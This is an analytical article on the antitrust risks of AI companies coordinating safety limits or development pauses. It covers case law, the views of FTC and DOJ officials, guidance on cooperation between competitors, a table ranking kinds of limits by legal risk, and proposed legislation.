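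The companies' best defence on the merits is probably that they never agreed to slow down. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs need to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Altman's specific pledge that day was to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Neither man named a model that he would delay. Google then released four new models by mid-November, which suggests that it had not agreed to slow down.

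The weeks of joint work that Lehane described could be more damaging. He compared it to airlines helping one another with safety. The work was probably lawful if the companies shared only technical findings, but it would be harder to defend if they also discussed when to release their models. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the internal documents they now lack.

The companies also face the opposite complaint. On 12 November, nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the nonprofits won, the companies would be stopping under a court order, which is not a conspiracy.

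### What antitrust officials say

Current and former officials mostly reject a special exemption for AI companies, though they give different reasons. A legal analysis published by Mondaq collects their statements from September 2026.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," suggesting that large companies would use both to keep competitors out. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products and have no exception for AI.

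Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He also said AI companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products. Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the division, likewise thought existing law could accommodate safety work, and offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. On 17 September he said none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

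By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says they wanted a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. That is far more than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had suggested. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

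Antitrust specialists outside government are also wary of giving AI companies special protection to slow down together. Most of the expert panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if officials excused harm to competition for the sake of safety, they would face demands to do the same for many other social goals.

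### Guidance on safety cooperation

Woodward said his department was considering updating its 2014 joint policy with the FTC on sharing cybersecurity information. Under that policy, companies can exchange technical details of threats, such as the signature of a piece of malware or a defence against it, with little antitrust risk. The policy doesn't offer the same assurance about exchanging prices, production levels or business plans. Congress went further in 2015 by passing an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information. That is a precedent for a narrow exemption for security work, although it didn't let companies delay products together.

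The agencies are also replacing their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which the Biden administration withdrew in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in early 2026. They had issued no replacement by July, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, and some of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November.

New guidelines may not help the largest AI companies much unless they deal with safety specifically. The old guidelines included a "safety zone" for cooperation among companies with no more than 20 percent of a market between them. One submission to the inquiry proposed a limit of 25 percent for joint research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together would presumably exceed either limit.

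In the meantime, a company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this route, and it would suit a specific plan, such as a shared test for cyberattack skills.

None of this would prevent a case like Buist. Guidance describes what the agencies intend to do, and a judge may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. The waiver Amodei asked for would therefore protect companies from their customers' lawsuits only if it came from Congress or under a power Congress had granted. Guidance can also change when the officials behind it do, and the antitrust division had at least three heads during 2026.

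### Which limits carry the most legal risk

The table gives a rough ranking, by antitrust risk, of the limits competitors might agree on. Access limits generally carry the least risk, conduct limits somewhat more, and development limits the most. The ranking is a judgement based on the cases above, and no court has ruled on any of these examples.

| What competitors agree on | Kind of limit | Legal risk | Main reason |
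|---|---|---|---|
| A common format for agents' permissions | Access | Low | Any company can use it, and each decides how strict to be |
| Sharing technical reports of malicious servers | Access | Low | It closely resembles the sharing covered by the 2014 policy |
| Human approval for large payments | Conduct | Low to moderate | It restricts a product feature but protects customers |
| Shared safety tests, with each company choosing its own release date | Development | Moderate | The companies might reveal their release plans to one another |
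| Cutting off a company that rejects a safety rule | Access | High | Courts can treat it as a boycott of a competitor |
| A three-month wait before every release | Development | High | It delays competing products |
| A ceiling on model capability | Development | Very high | It limits how good products can become, with no fixed end |

Antitrust risk depends on more than the kind of limit. One company can normally decide which servers an agent may use as a routine matter. But if the largest AI companies jointly boycotted a smaller competitor by denying its agents access to tools they needed, the smaller company could have a strong claim, even if it had been careless about safety.

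Limits on what agents may do carry less antitrust risk when they address a specific danger and leave companies free to be stricter. An agreement that a person must approve agents' payments above $500 would still let companies compete on price, speed and the quality of their agents. The agreement would be riskier if the companies also agreed on what to charge for the approval.

The limits with the greatest legal risk are those meant to slow development, which is unfortunate for anyone worried mainly about the most advanced models. Companies also gain the most by breaking these limits, so they are the limits that most need commitments and checks, which would help to prove an agreement in an antitrust case.

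### What a statute would change

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If Congress required companies to stop development when a model crossed a stated threshold, each company would stop because it was legally required to. With no agreement to prove, most of the section 1 problem would disappear. The government could also punish a company that kept going, which no one could do under a voluntary pause.

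The law would have to require the pause, not just encourage it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had fixed prices argued that government officials knew of their programme and had tacitly approved it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. President Trump's signature on the White House accord therefore wouldn't protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to coordinate release dates. The accord itself is much less risky because it calls for internal controls and audits at each company, not product delays.

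Existing statutes give a pause little antitrust protection. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which lowers the legal risk of joint research. The Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pause is meant to do.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft of a bill by Anthropic. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the Department of Commerce of an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. It would have to show that the model could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's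 control.

A company that obeyed such an order would face little risk under section 1. But the draft, as Baker Botts describes it, covers halting a dangerous model, not every similar model. Competitors that agreed to pause as well, as in Alaga and Schuett's third step, would still be acting on their own agreement. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed at the end of November would cover more of these competitors, because the law would impose it on every company whose model qualified.

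Ferguson's objection would also apply to a statute, since compulsory rules can protect large companies from competitors. Felstead thought in June that legislation was the least likely solution in the near term. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many voters told pollsters that AI had influenced their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form any effort on AI would take.
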